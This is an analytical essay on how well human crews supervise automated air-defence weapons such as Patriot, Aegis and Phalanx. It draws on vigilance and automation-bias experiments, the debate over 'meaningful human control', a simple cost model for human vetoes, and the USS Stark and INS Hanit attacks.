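Armed forces have published almost no cases in which a crew stopped a mistaken shot, so most evidence on how well people can catch these mistakes comes from experiments. A supervisor can lose attention during a long quiet watch, accept a wrong label without checking it, or take too long to understand a situation the machine has been handling. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

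### Losing attention on a quiet watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators became less efficient on long watches. Mackworth built a plain clock face with one pointer that jumped forward about once a second. About 12 times in half an hour, or about once in every 150 jumps, the pointer made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. Participants typically did this for two hours.

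Participants' accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. A break after half an hour restored it completely. Warning them to expect more signals on one part of the dial made no difference. Because of these findings, the air force cut its operators' shifts sharply.

In 2005, Hawley and colleagues reviewed for the Army the existing research on automation. They reported that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Air defence crews wait much longer than that for something to happen, and most Patriot crews in the 2003 war never fired. Designers often try to keep operators alert by making them keep a log, but people can write entries without thinking about what they mean.

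Mackworth's participants had to detect the signal themselves, whereas Patriot or Aegis detects the target and alerts the crew. An inattentive supervisor is therefore more likely to miss the information that would show an alert is wrong, such as where friendly jets usually fly, than to miss the alert itself. The officer on HMS *Gloucester* who recognised a Silkworm missile in 1991 had been watching friendly jets for some time.

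### Accepting a wrong label

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

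People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. An armed force that gives its operators a short introduction to a system and then puts them on watch therefore risks having them rely on it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, the rates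 were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets' training may explain this, but so may other things. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance, so the public had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores only partly addresses this, because the cadets had also passed a selective admissions process and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove what caused the difference.

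The experiment probably understates the problem for a real weapon. Its advice was wrong half the time, while a weapon's labels are usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. Hawley and colleagues also report that more reliable automation does more harm when it finally fails.

The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they miss something because a machine has not alerted them to it. The error USS *Gettysburg*'s crew made in 2024, when friendly IFF replies failed to appear, was closer to the second kind.

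### Taking back control

An operator who has only been watching needs time to work out what is happening before stepping in. Hawley thinks this is what General Vane meant by "one minute of panic" in a Patriot control station.

The closest experimental evidence comes from drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, estimated how many drones one person could supervise. In the simplest model, a drone can fly alone for N seconds and then needs the operator for I seconds, so one person can supervise

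N / I + 1

drones. If each drone flies alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the answer is six. But a drone may also have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't yet grasped that it needs help. If waiting adds five seconds each time, the answer falls to 50/15 + 1, or about four.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, this waiting reduced the estimated number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. They also tested an "on the loop" mode, in which the drones acted unless the operator objected. Operators' delays in understanding the situation alone still reduced that number by 36%. A drone can often circle while it waits, but a supervisor who responds that slowly to an anti-ship missile may lose the chance to decide.

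Hawley and colleagues blame part of the delay on engineers' habit of automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks may not form a sensible job, so the operator never learns how the whole process works and can't easily take it over. Operators also lose skills they no longer use. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues repeated a worry that automated systems were "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work by hand. Few such people can still be on watch today.

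### Distrusting a machine that is right

A supervisor can also reject a correct label or withhold a necessary shot. Hawley, best known for criticising crews' excessive trust in Patriot, also warns that crews who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed by a large ballistic missile attack. The 2005 review cites experiments in which trust recovered slowly after automation had failed. When the faults followed a pattern, people began to trust the machine again once they understood the pattern.

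The West Point results seem to show a lot of distrust. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. But these figures probably include people who had no reason to change their answer. The AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier pictures each should have produced about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

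trials with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The true rate of distrust could be much lower.

There are few clear examples of this error in combat. The loss of protection on the Israeli warship *Hanit* in 2006 may be one, although its captain had good reason to worry about friendly aircraft nearby.

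### More tracks than one person can follow

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, also studied what happens when one person has more weapons to control. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight towards urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on all three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Air traffic controllers show a similar drop in performance with 17 aircraft compared with 10 or 11. Performance declined when people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

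A supervisor who has 66 seconds to judge incoming missiles, the time budget for the slower ones, would exceed the 70% limit with five missiles if each judgement takes ten seconds. Four missiles would take up 61% of the time, five would take up 76%, and seven would need more time than there is. The 70% limit comes from longer sessions, though, and people may be able to work harder for a single minute.

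Other duties also compete for attention. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes a Tomahawk cruise missile simulation in which operators also had to answer chat messages. Some fixated on the messages and neglected the missiles. The captain's adviser on USS *Vincennes* had a similar problem, having to send radio reports as well as watch the air picture.

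### How close the experiments come to a combat centre

Most laboratory participants work alone on a task they have just learned, and their mistakes kill no one. A ship's crew has years of training and can spot one another's errors, but may also be exhausted and under fire. It isn't obvious which group should do better. Mackworth found that a motivating telephone message sharply improved a tired participant's performance, so real danger might make a crew more alert. But danger can also distort perception, as it may have done on *Vincennes*.

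After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress, which produced the most realistic experiment in this literature. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes tests in a simulated combat centre, with many ambiguous tracks near a coast. Experienced officers using the Navy's existing displays mixed up track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, for example, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some also kept their first assessment of a track regardless of new information.

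The officers made almost the same errors that investigators had considered in the *Vincennes* case, even though they were not under fire. Stress may have played a smaller part in 1988 than the theory of "scenario fulfillment" suggests. Human memory and a display that made people rely on it could have been enough to cause the errors.

### Did the Army and the Navy teach different habits?

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the US Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, which has similar modes. They argue that the Army taught its crews to favour the machine, while the Navy taught its crews to favour human judgement.

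| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | in 2002, automatic engagement was the default | people should normally make the decisions |
| Training | "rote drills" and trust in the system | warnings that equipment such as IFF can fail |
| Identifying a track | crews largely accepted the computer's label | several qualified sailors take part, even in an automatic mode |
| Main accident cited | 2003: crews fired at tracks the computer had mislabelled | 1988: *Vincennes*'s crew overlooked correct data |

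This comparison is convincing for the Patriot, because the Army's own inquiry also criticised the training, but it is weaker for the Navy. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and the label on Flight 655's track was "unknown assumed enemy". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita are therefore wrong to say that Aegis identified the flight as a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise this, though the crew did overlook good data.

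The Navy's training was also less sceptical of IFF than the paper suggests. The paper quotes a 1991 Navy manual that warns IFF may be faulty and tells crews to send aircraft to look at the contact. But the manual also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this advice would treat a friendly jet as hostile if it did not reply, which is roughly what happened on *Gettysburg*.

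*Gettysburg* shot down the F/A-18 a month after the paper was published, and investigators partly blamed over-reliance on technology, a habit the paper associates with the Army. In both naval cases an experienced captain made the decision, so reserving it for a senior officer did not prevent the error. Some Army Patriot crews, despite their training, reportedly did not fire at false tracks.

Four shootdowns in 36 years are too few to separate the effect of training from the effects of faulty IFF, poor displays and different enemies. But they suggest that a service's general attitude to automation matters less than whether the crew knows how its equipment can fail and whether it has done so that day.

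### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Displays have the best experimental support. In the main test that Morrison and colleagues report, eight expert Navy teams each ran two scenarios with their usual equipment alone and two with a new display as well. The display showed where a track had been, which actions were due, and the evidence for and against the current assessment. Teams using it identified significantly more of the important contacts early on and took more of the necessary defensive actions in time. They also spent less time asking each other for basic facts.

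Officers said the list of evidence would help them avoid firing at friendly or neutral aircraft, but the experiment didn't measure wrongful shots or test each part of the display separately. It is therefore stronger evidence for better displays in general than for showing uncertainty in particular. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. They were evidently paying attention to reliability, but the experimenters had assigned those descriptions at random, so an adviser with a good description was no more likely to be right. A display that shows confidence in a wrong label could likewise make a careful crew more likely to fire.

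Training crews on hard cases also has some support. The Army's trial of it went well, and Hawley argues that crews learn when to trust a system only by working through "tough cases." The West Point result is consistent with this. The main limitation is that instructors can simulate only the faults they know about, so they could not have simulated the false tracks that Patriot crews saw in Kuwait.

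ARI argues that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and wants the Pentagon to certify a system before it awards a contract. The argument holds for Patriot's missile criteria, which were too broad and which training could not have narrowed. It is less persuasive about training in general, because a crew that knows the criteria are too broad can at least look for a second source of information.

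Mackworth showed that rest breaks work well in the laboratory, and an armed force could introduce them without changing the weapon. They require more people, because someone has to take over each console. Patriot crews' shifts on deployment are far longer than anything in the vigilance experiments. Handovers also carry a risk, because the person taking over has to build up a picture of the traffic. The watch on *Gettysburg* was changing over shortly before the ship fired. Staggering the breaks so that only one person changes at a time would reduce that risk, though nobody seems to have tested this with air defence crews. Rest breaks are separate from rotating people between jobs, which Hawley wants the Army to do less.

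Deliberate false alarms have the least supporting evidence. The system occasionally shows a crew an invented target, so that they have something to detect and can learn how well they did. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. The US Army included false signals in a series of 14 vigilance experiments more than half a century ago, but the participants were inexperienced trainees in a soundproof booth.

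Such drills could make an air defence crew slower to respond to a real missile if most alarms turn out to be tests, or quicker to fire at a false track if the crew are rewarded only for speed. The drills would have to include mislabelled friendly aircraft as well as missiles, and crews would have to be rewarded for holding fire when they should. The launchers would also have to be disabled during the drills, because a crew might otherwise fire at a simulated missile they believed was real.

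## Was the human supervision meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in 2012, and in the paper it added that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to does not have such control.

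Other people soon dropped the words "individual attacks" and wrote only of "meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists what the shorter phrase could mean: control over the weapon, over its selection and attack of targets, or over each attack. A captain can have one of these kinds of control over Phalanx without having the others. A captain who switches the gun to automatic for ten minutes still controls the weapon, since the crew can turn it off, but no longer selects the targets. Whether the captain controls each attack depends on whether "attack" means one burst or the whole defence of the ship.

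Some lawyers think the phrase is too vague to use. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, recommends adopting the standard but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" until someone defines what it means in practice. Docherty's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) replies that the law already relies on loose terms such as "effective control", which courts and governments have made more precise over time. That is a fair defence of using the phrase in a treaty, but we need a fuller account of control to judge what crews have already done.

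### Four accounts of control

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, derived a standard from how armed forces already use weapons. They found three elements:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give people effective control over its use.

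A month later, CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the paper, specified in a statement to a UN meeting that the testing takes place in a realistic operating environment.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, note that an autonomous weapon fires in response to its surroundings, so the person who switches it on does not choose the exact target, time or place. They propose three kinds of limits to reduce or compensate for this uncertainty. Users can restrict the weapon itself, for example by setting which targets it may attack and for how long. They can restrict its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out of the area. And they can supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. Boulanin and colleagues interpret the law as requiring users to be reasonably certain what the weapon will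 do in an attack and able to limit its effects.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an account of meaningful human control that doesn't require anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the moral reasons of those who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. If the crew have a reason not to shoot at friendly aircraft, the weapon must not fire when one approaches, whether the software recognises the aircraft or an officer turns a key to prevent firing. Tracing means that for any outcome, at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible. An officer who accepts full responsibility for a gun that can't tell friends from enemies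 may meet the tracing condition but not the tracking one.

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who studied how armed forces choose targets, argued that the debate focuses too much on the final moment before an attack. Before a planned air strike, staff officers select the target, estimate the damage and choose the bomb. The pilot may then release a guided bomb at coordinates without seeing what is there. If only the last person's deliberation counted, much ordinary bombing would lack meaningful control. Ekelhof therefore argued that control is spread across the whole process and the many people in it. Her argument fits planned strikes better than air defence, because the staff planning a strike know the target. Nobody on a warship knows in advance which objects will appear, so planners can decide only what kinds of object the ship may fire at.

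### The argument that control has become meaningless

Bode and Watts support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they think other campaigners have been too lenient towards air defence. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Control is meaningful only if the people who use a weapon can deliberate about a specific target before it fires.
2. To do so, they must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They must also understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choices. And they must be able to abort.
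3. Air defence crews often can't meet these conditions.
4. The cause lies in how people and automation work together, so better training helps but can't solve the problem.
5. Governments have carried on adding automation although specialists have known about the problem for decades.
6. By doing so, they have made thin control seem acceptable without ever defending it in public.

They conclude that human control over particular shots is meaningless in some situations, and that a treaty based on current practice could make this standard of control permanent.

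Bode and Watts's argument depends mostly on the demand for deliberation. They quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who wants people to deliberate about a target before "any and every attack". If every burst is an attack, no close-in gun in automatic mode could meet that demand, whatever its accident record. They defend the demand by arguing that limits set in advance can fail and leave the operator with nothing useful to do. That is true, but deliberation at the console can fail too. The crew of USS *Vincennes* had an active role and still shot down an airliner.

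Bode and Watts base their claim that crews often fail to meet the conditions mainly on five shootdowns: the three airliners of 1988, 2014 and 2020, and the two jets that Patriots destroyed in 2003. They chose these cases because accidents produce the most public information about operators. The cases show that crews can fail to meet the conditions, with terrible results, but not how often. Bode and Watts also say that the weapon's mode is uncertain for two of the airliners.

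They also use the weapons' reaction times to estimate roughly how little time crews have to deliberate. But these figures are for automatic mode, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

Crews have sometimes met the conditions. The officer on HMS *Gloucester* who recognised a Silkworm missile in 1991 knew the local air traffic well and had about a minute and a half. If Riggs's sources are right, some Patriot crews in 2003 looked at false missile tracks, doubted them and held fire. A study that included such cases might find that air defence crews lose meaningful control mainly when they have very little time or when nobody has told them about a fault. That claim would be narrower than Bode and Watts's and easier to defend.

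An American law provides some of the best support for Bode and Watts's claim that minimal human control has come to seem normal. They report that since 1987 the law has forbidden ballistic missile defences to fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody has ever defined an affirmative human decision. Hawley wrote that the Army could satisfy the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. If switching to automatic mode counts as such a decision, the Patriot that fired at a non-existent Scud in January 1991 met the requirement, although nobody approved the shot.

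Reactions to accidents count against the claim. After *Vincennes*, the US Navy funded research on displays, and after the 2003 shootdowns, commanders stopped Patriot crews from firing without specific permission. When the Navy relieved the captain of USS *Gettysburg* of command, it treated him as someone who should have exercised real judgement. Bode and Watts know about the earlier changes but regard them as tactical adjustments that did not address the larger question. They also object that individual operators take the blame for faults in a weapon's design, and the Army's attempt to reprimand the Patriot tactical director supports this. There is good evidence that governments left the required level of control undefined, but much less that they accepted minimal control after it had led to the deaths of their own airmen.

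### The case for the defence

Supervised autonomous weapons mostly fire at missiles, rockets and shells, which carry no people. Over open sea, a fast object flying low towards a warship is very likely to be a missile. A captain who knows what is nearby can therefore decide in advance to shoot at every such object, since judging each one separately would always lead to the same decision. The gun covers a small area, and its crew can leave it in automatic mode for only a short time, so the captain's knowledge stays current. People wrote the firing criteria and can test them, and the crew can still switch the gun off if something unexpected appears.

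Horowitz and Scharre wrote on the legal website Just Security that campaigners are worried about future weapons. They argued that a definition of meaningful human control that rules out many weapons in use for decades "without controversy" must therefore have missed what is new about autonomy.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was pressing for a treaty that would have covered Iron Dome and Phalanx, because both use sensors to select targets. But Docherty, who wrote a 2020 paper for the campaign, thought the treaty was unlikely to restrict them, since they "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Docherty's reasons were that they operate within tight parameters and in relatively controlled surroundings, that they target munitions and not people, and that a person can override them.

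In the same paper, Docherty writes that flipping a switch to turn a weapon on isn't enough, and that operators need sufficient time to deliberate. Phalanx has trouble meeting this standard, because a crew in automatic mode has done little more than flip the switch, and a missile leaves them seconds. The two positions are consistent only if tight limits on the weapon can make up for the missing time. Bode and Watts deny this, saying that other limits should not outweigh the human role at the point of use. This is their main disagreement with the Campaign, and more evidence about reaction times would not settle it.

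The defence that these weapons target "munitions rather than people" in controlled surroundings is weaker where friendly aircraft fly nearby. The crew want to hit munitions, but a jet can meet the same criteria as a missile, and the airspace over Kuwait in 2003 was hardly controlled.

The two sides have mostly argued about different weapons. Docherty defends Iron Dome and Phalanx, while the shootdowns that Bode and Watts study involved Aegis, Patriot, Buk and Tor. Phalanx's accidents would test the Campaign's claim better. The guns that hit USS *Missouri* and USS *Iwo Jima* and shot down an American A-6 were apparently all in automatic mode with friendly forces close by. These accidents suggest that Phalanx stays within the bounds only if someone keeps its surroundings clear, whereas Docherty treats clear surroundings as a fact about the weapon.

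Campaigners have also described the existing weapons inconsistently. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) says that some deployed systems already make the final choice of target. But Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* says there are no verified reports yet of weapons that choose a target, and the time and place of an attack, without human approval. According to the Pentagon, USS *Jarrett*'s Phalanx did this in 1991 when it fired at a cloud of chaff. The campaigners may not count defensive guns, or they may count switching to automatic mode as approval, which would concede most of the defence's case.

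### Five cases

The table applies the four accounts, and the conditions that Bode and Watts set, to five uses of these weapons. Bode and Watts judged the 1988 and 2003 cases themselves. The other verdicts come from applying each account or set of conditions to the known facts, and its authors might disagree with some of them. Ekelhof describes where control lies but sets no standard for how much is enough, so that column shows whether the earlier stages of the process worked as intended.

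| Case | Horowitz and Scharre | Boulanin and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Ekelhof | Bode and Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode against a missile, open sea | yes | yes | yes, if the crew keep friends clear | yes | no: no time to question the track |
| Iron Dome in a rocket barrage | probably | probably | probably | probably | doubtful: seconds for each rocket |
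| Aegis on *Vincennes*, 1988 | no: the captain had false information | partly: people chose the target, but airliners were flying nearby | no: the airliner's climb and civilian code changed nothing | partly: people acted at every stage but made serious errors | no: the crew misread the situation |
| Patriot, 2003 | no: poor testing and training | no: broad criteria, friendly jets all around | no: the system treated jets as missiles | no: the planning failed too | no: crews lacked the knowledge to question the label |
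| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | no: vital information was missing | partly: people chose the target, but friendly jets were returning | no: friendly jets looked like missiles | no: the crew did not help plan the strike | no: the crew did not know their IFF had failed |

Human supervision of Patriot in 2003 was not meaningful by any of the tests. This conclusion holds even though it is uncertain whether the computer mislabelled the F/A-18 or reported a nonexistent missile near it. In either case, the crews could not tell that the track was wrong, and the Army had not prepared them to find out.

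Whether human supervision of Phalanx was meaningful depends on the standard used. People can agree that a missile was five seconds away and that nobody examined the track, and still disagree about whether a decision made beforehand is enough. If a friendly ship or aircraft were near the line of fire, the gun would fail most of the other tests as well, because the captain could no longer be confident about what it would hit.

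Iron Dome is hard to judge, mainly because nobody outside Israel's armed forces knows how often crews use automatic mode in a barrage, how long they have for each rocket, or how they keep aircraft out of the way. It has one advantage under the tracking condition, because its computer predicts where a rocket will land, which is close to the reason a person would have for shooting it down. The system can still misidentify what it detects, as it did in 2018 when it misidentified machine-gun fire as a rocket.

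*Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* are harder to judge. In both cases a captain decided to fire, and neither was simply following a computer's recommendation. By Article 36's 2015 explanation, the captains probably had more meaningful control than anyone else in the table. They do less well by the other standards, which also depend on whether the decision was well informed. That seems right, since a captain who is mistaken about what is on the screen can't direct force at the intended target. But it makes "meaningful" partly a judgement about the quality of the decision, and people who know that a shot killed friends or civilians can always find something the crew misunderstood.

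One way to reduce this hindsight bias is to apply the same conditions to crews who tried hard to get it right. In 2024 the crew of the German frigate *Hessen* fired at an American drone only after asking their allies about it. They had checked their information about as well as anyone could ask, but they still misunderstood the situation because another headquarters hadn't shared what it knew. If that counts as a failure of meaningful control, the failure lies more with the network of commands than with the crew.

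The five cases also differ in who would be responsible under the tracing condition. On *Gettysburg*, it would be the captain, but also anyone who knew that the IFF equipment was unreliable and left it in use. The Patriot crews in 2003 are hard to blame, because the Army had taught them to trust the system and hadn't warned them of its known faults. Patriot's developers and testers best understood what errors it could make, but none of them was in the control station.

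### Refinements since 2025

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, written for an international commission that the Dutch government set up, Bode (2025) restates the air defence argument. Governments now promise some form of human control or oversight in many declarations, but they don't say how good it must be. Bode argues that they set that standard through their everyday use of weapons. The argument now also covers loitering munitions and software that recommends targets to military staff.

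Bode writes that the quality of control is "compromised" and that states appear to accept a "reduced" human role in air defence, which is more careful than the 2021 study's description of control as meaningless. The newer wording is easier to defend, because a crew that can switch a gun off has some control, even if it can't assess each shot. Bode's wider scope also takes in staff who use software to plan attacks, and they seldom have a missile seconds away from them. If their control is weak too, short deadlines can't be the only cause.

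The air defence part still rests on the same five shootdowns, so the US Navy's findings on *Gettysburg*, published at the end of 2025, are a useful test on a case that Bode did not select. The findings support the claim that crews may not understand their equipment or their situation, but give less support to the claim that automation has reduced people to passive supervisors, since the captain and his crew identified the targets and decided to fire.

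In 2026, ARI proposed that the Pentagon certify a weapon before awarding a contract. This would avoid hindsight, because nobody would yet know which shots would go wrong. The standard would also have to be measurable, such as the share of wrong labels that trained crews catch in realistic trials. The West Point experiment measured something similar, but none of the four accounts specifies how many missed errors would be too many.

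## When does a human veto help, and when does it do harm?

A supervisor can have meaningful control and still make things worse. An officer who understands the situation well but needs ten seconds to be sure may lose the ship if the missile is five seconds away. A supervisor who knows little more than the computer might still occasionally spot a friendly jet, which is worthwhile if supervision has no drawbacks. Whether supervision is advisable depends on how many wrongful shots and how many proper ones it prevents.

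We can compare three arrangements. In the first, a supervisor must approve each shot (in the loop). In the second, the weapon fires automatically unless the supervisor vetoes it (on the loop). In the third, which vehicle protection systems come close to, the weapon fires automatically and no one can veto it.

### A simple model

Suppose the computer has marked a track as hostile. Let

- q be the chance that the track is not hostile
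- h be the chance that the supervisor catches such a mistake in time
- f be the chance that the supervisor wrongly stops, or fatally delays, a proper shot
- A be the cost of a wrongful shot
- B be the cost of a missed attacker.

Compared with automatic fire, a veto saves A with probability q × h and loses B with probability (1 − q) × f. It therefore pays when

q × h × A > (1 − q) × f × B

Suppose, using invented numbers, that h = 0.5, f = 0.02, A = 100 and B = 200. If one hostile label in a hundred is wrong, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 3.96, so the veto does harm. If one in five is wrong, the left side is 10 and the right side is 3.2, so the veto helps. It breaks even when about 7% of hostile labels are wrong.

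The same formula applies when a supervisor must approve each shot, but the values differ. This supervisor will probably catch more mistakes but also block more proper shots, so let h be 0.7 and f be 0.1. The table gives the expected loss per track, assuming the weapon destroys whatever it fires at.

| Share of hostile labels that are wrong | Automatic, no veto | Automatic with veto | Approval of each shot |
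|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **1.0** | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| 20% | 20.0 | **13.2** | 22.0 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 27.0 | **25.0** |

Each arrangement is best under some conditions, and the choice depends most on q. The same weapon can have different values of q, depending on how many friendly aircraft and how many enemies are nearby. In 2003, 18% of Patriot engagements were wrongful, which is well above the break-even point, while the 1% or 2% for American ships in the Red Sea is well below it. Both figures count shots that people had already had some chance to stop, so the true values of q were probably higher.

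When the supervisor has less time, h falls and f is likely to rise. A supervisor who freezes altogether does no harm under a veto, because the weapon carries on as if nobody were there, but leaves the ship undefended if the weapon needs approval to fire.

### What the model leaves out

The model assigns no value to having a person accountable for a shot. Some people would keep a veto for that reason even if it caused the loss of a few more ships than the number of aircraft it saved. But a veto can make a supervisor take the blame for a fault in the weapon, as the Patriot tactical director nearly did in 2003. A supervisor who fears blame for one kind of error will also make more errors of the other kind.

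A may need to be higher, because shooting down a neutral country's aircraft could start a war and an airliner may carry more people than a warship. If A were 800 instead of 100, the break-even point would fall from 7% to about 1%, and the veto would do more good than harm in many more places. Losing a warship can also start a war, so B may need to be higher too.

The model also treats each track separately, but a crew chooses a mode in advance, and that mode applies to everything that meets the weapon's criteria until the crew changes it. The relevant q is therefore an average over the whole period. Because q rises when a carrier's jets return and falls once they have landed, the crew has reason to change the mode as traffic changes rather than keep the same one for a whole watch.

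Crews can also leave the weapon off. In the model, the loss from doing so is (1 − q) × B, or 160 when one label in five is wrong, far more than any figure in the table. With these values, a crew should prefer even an unsupervised gun to no gun unless more than two-thirds of its targets would be friendly. The cases of two warships hit by missiles while their automatic defences were off or idle give some idea of how this can happen.

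### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the formal investigation, found that the ship's Phalanx gun was in stand-by throughout the attack (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted copy).

The crew had the jet on their own radar for about eleven minutes. At 9:03 p.m. a radar operator asked to send it a warning, and the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the control room, replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, but nobody noticed until the officer saw the turn at about 9:07, around the time the jet fired its first missile. The sailor who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at about 8:50 and was still away. In the two minutes before the missile hit, the crew sent radio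 warnings and began to man the weapons console, but nobody gave an order to fire.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. An industry source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* replied that a crew can set the gun to search only for things that move like a rocket. This only partly addresses Brindel's worry, because a speed limit would exclude helicopters but not fighters, which can fly as fast as an Exocet, at about 600 miles an hour. His worry was reasonable, but it doesn't explain what happened, because the gun was not in manual mode either. Brindel also said that the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit,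 but Sharp's findings contradict this.

Habit explains more, since Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, according to a 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article, and American crews had come to treat them as routine. Their commanders also worried about firing rashly on a nearly friendly country. A Los Angeles Times columnist (1987) defended Brindel by arguing that jets that had locked their radars on to American ships had always veered off when warned.

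These are good reasons not to fire at the jet, for which q was very high, but they do little to justify leaving Phalanx in stand-by. Once the missiles were in the air, a small, fast object coming straight at the ship just above the sea was almost certainly an attacker. The crew could have required approval for shots at aircraft while letting the gun fire automatically at anything that came within two miles, as long as friendly aircraft kept clear.

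They could also have prepared for an attack without firing. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. The destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards the ship.

Whether Phalanx would have saved *Stark* is less certain. Sharp concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship before it had to "absorb the first hit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's arc of fire, possibly in its blind zone, so the crew would probably have had to turn the ship as well. The gun also had an intermittent wiring fault, and the crew had not test-fired it since March. Brindel later blamed the ship's radars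 and electronics in a letter reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. But Phalanx has its own search radar, and a fault in another radar would not have kept the gun in stand-by.

### INS Hanit, 2006

On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah fired at least two anti-ship missiles at the Israeli warship *Hanit* off Beirut. One hit the ship and killed four sailors. The official inquiry found that an officer had deactivated Barak, the ship's anti-missile system, an hour before the attack without telling the captain, according to The Jerusalem Post. Early accounts had said that the captain turned off automatic systems because Israeli aircraft were nearby. On the morning of the attack, someone had raised the possibility that Hezbollah had such missiles, but senior officers aboard called the idea "imaginary and groundless". According to Ynetnews' *Ship crew didn't realize missile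 threat*, the crew also had not told the captain about a fault in one of the main radars.

Worry about aircraft may still have played a part. Kessner's (2006) report on the inquiry, *Committee*, quotes an unnamed source who thought it understandable that the captain "didn't keep the systems on full auto". Israeli aircraft were overhead, and nobody thought the enemy had anti-ship missiles.

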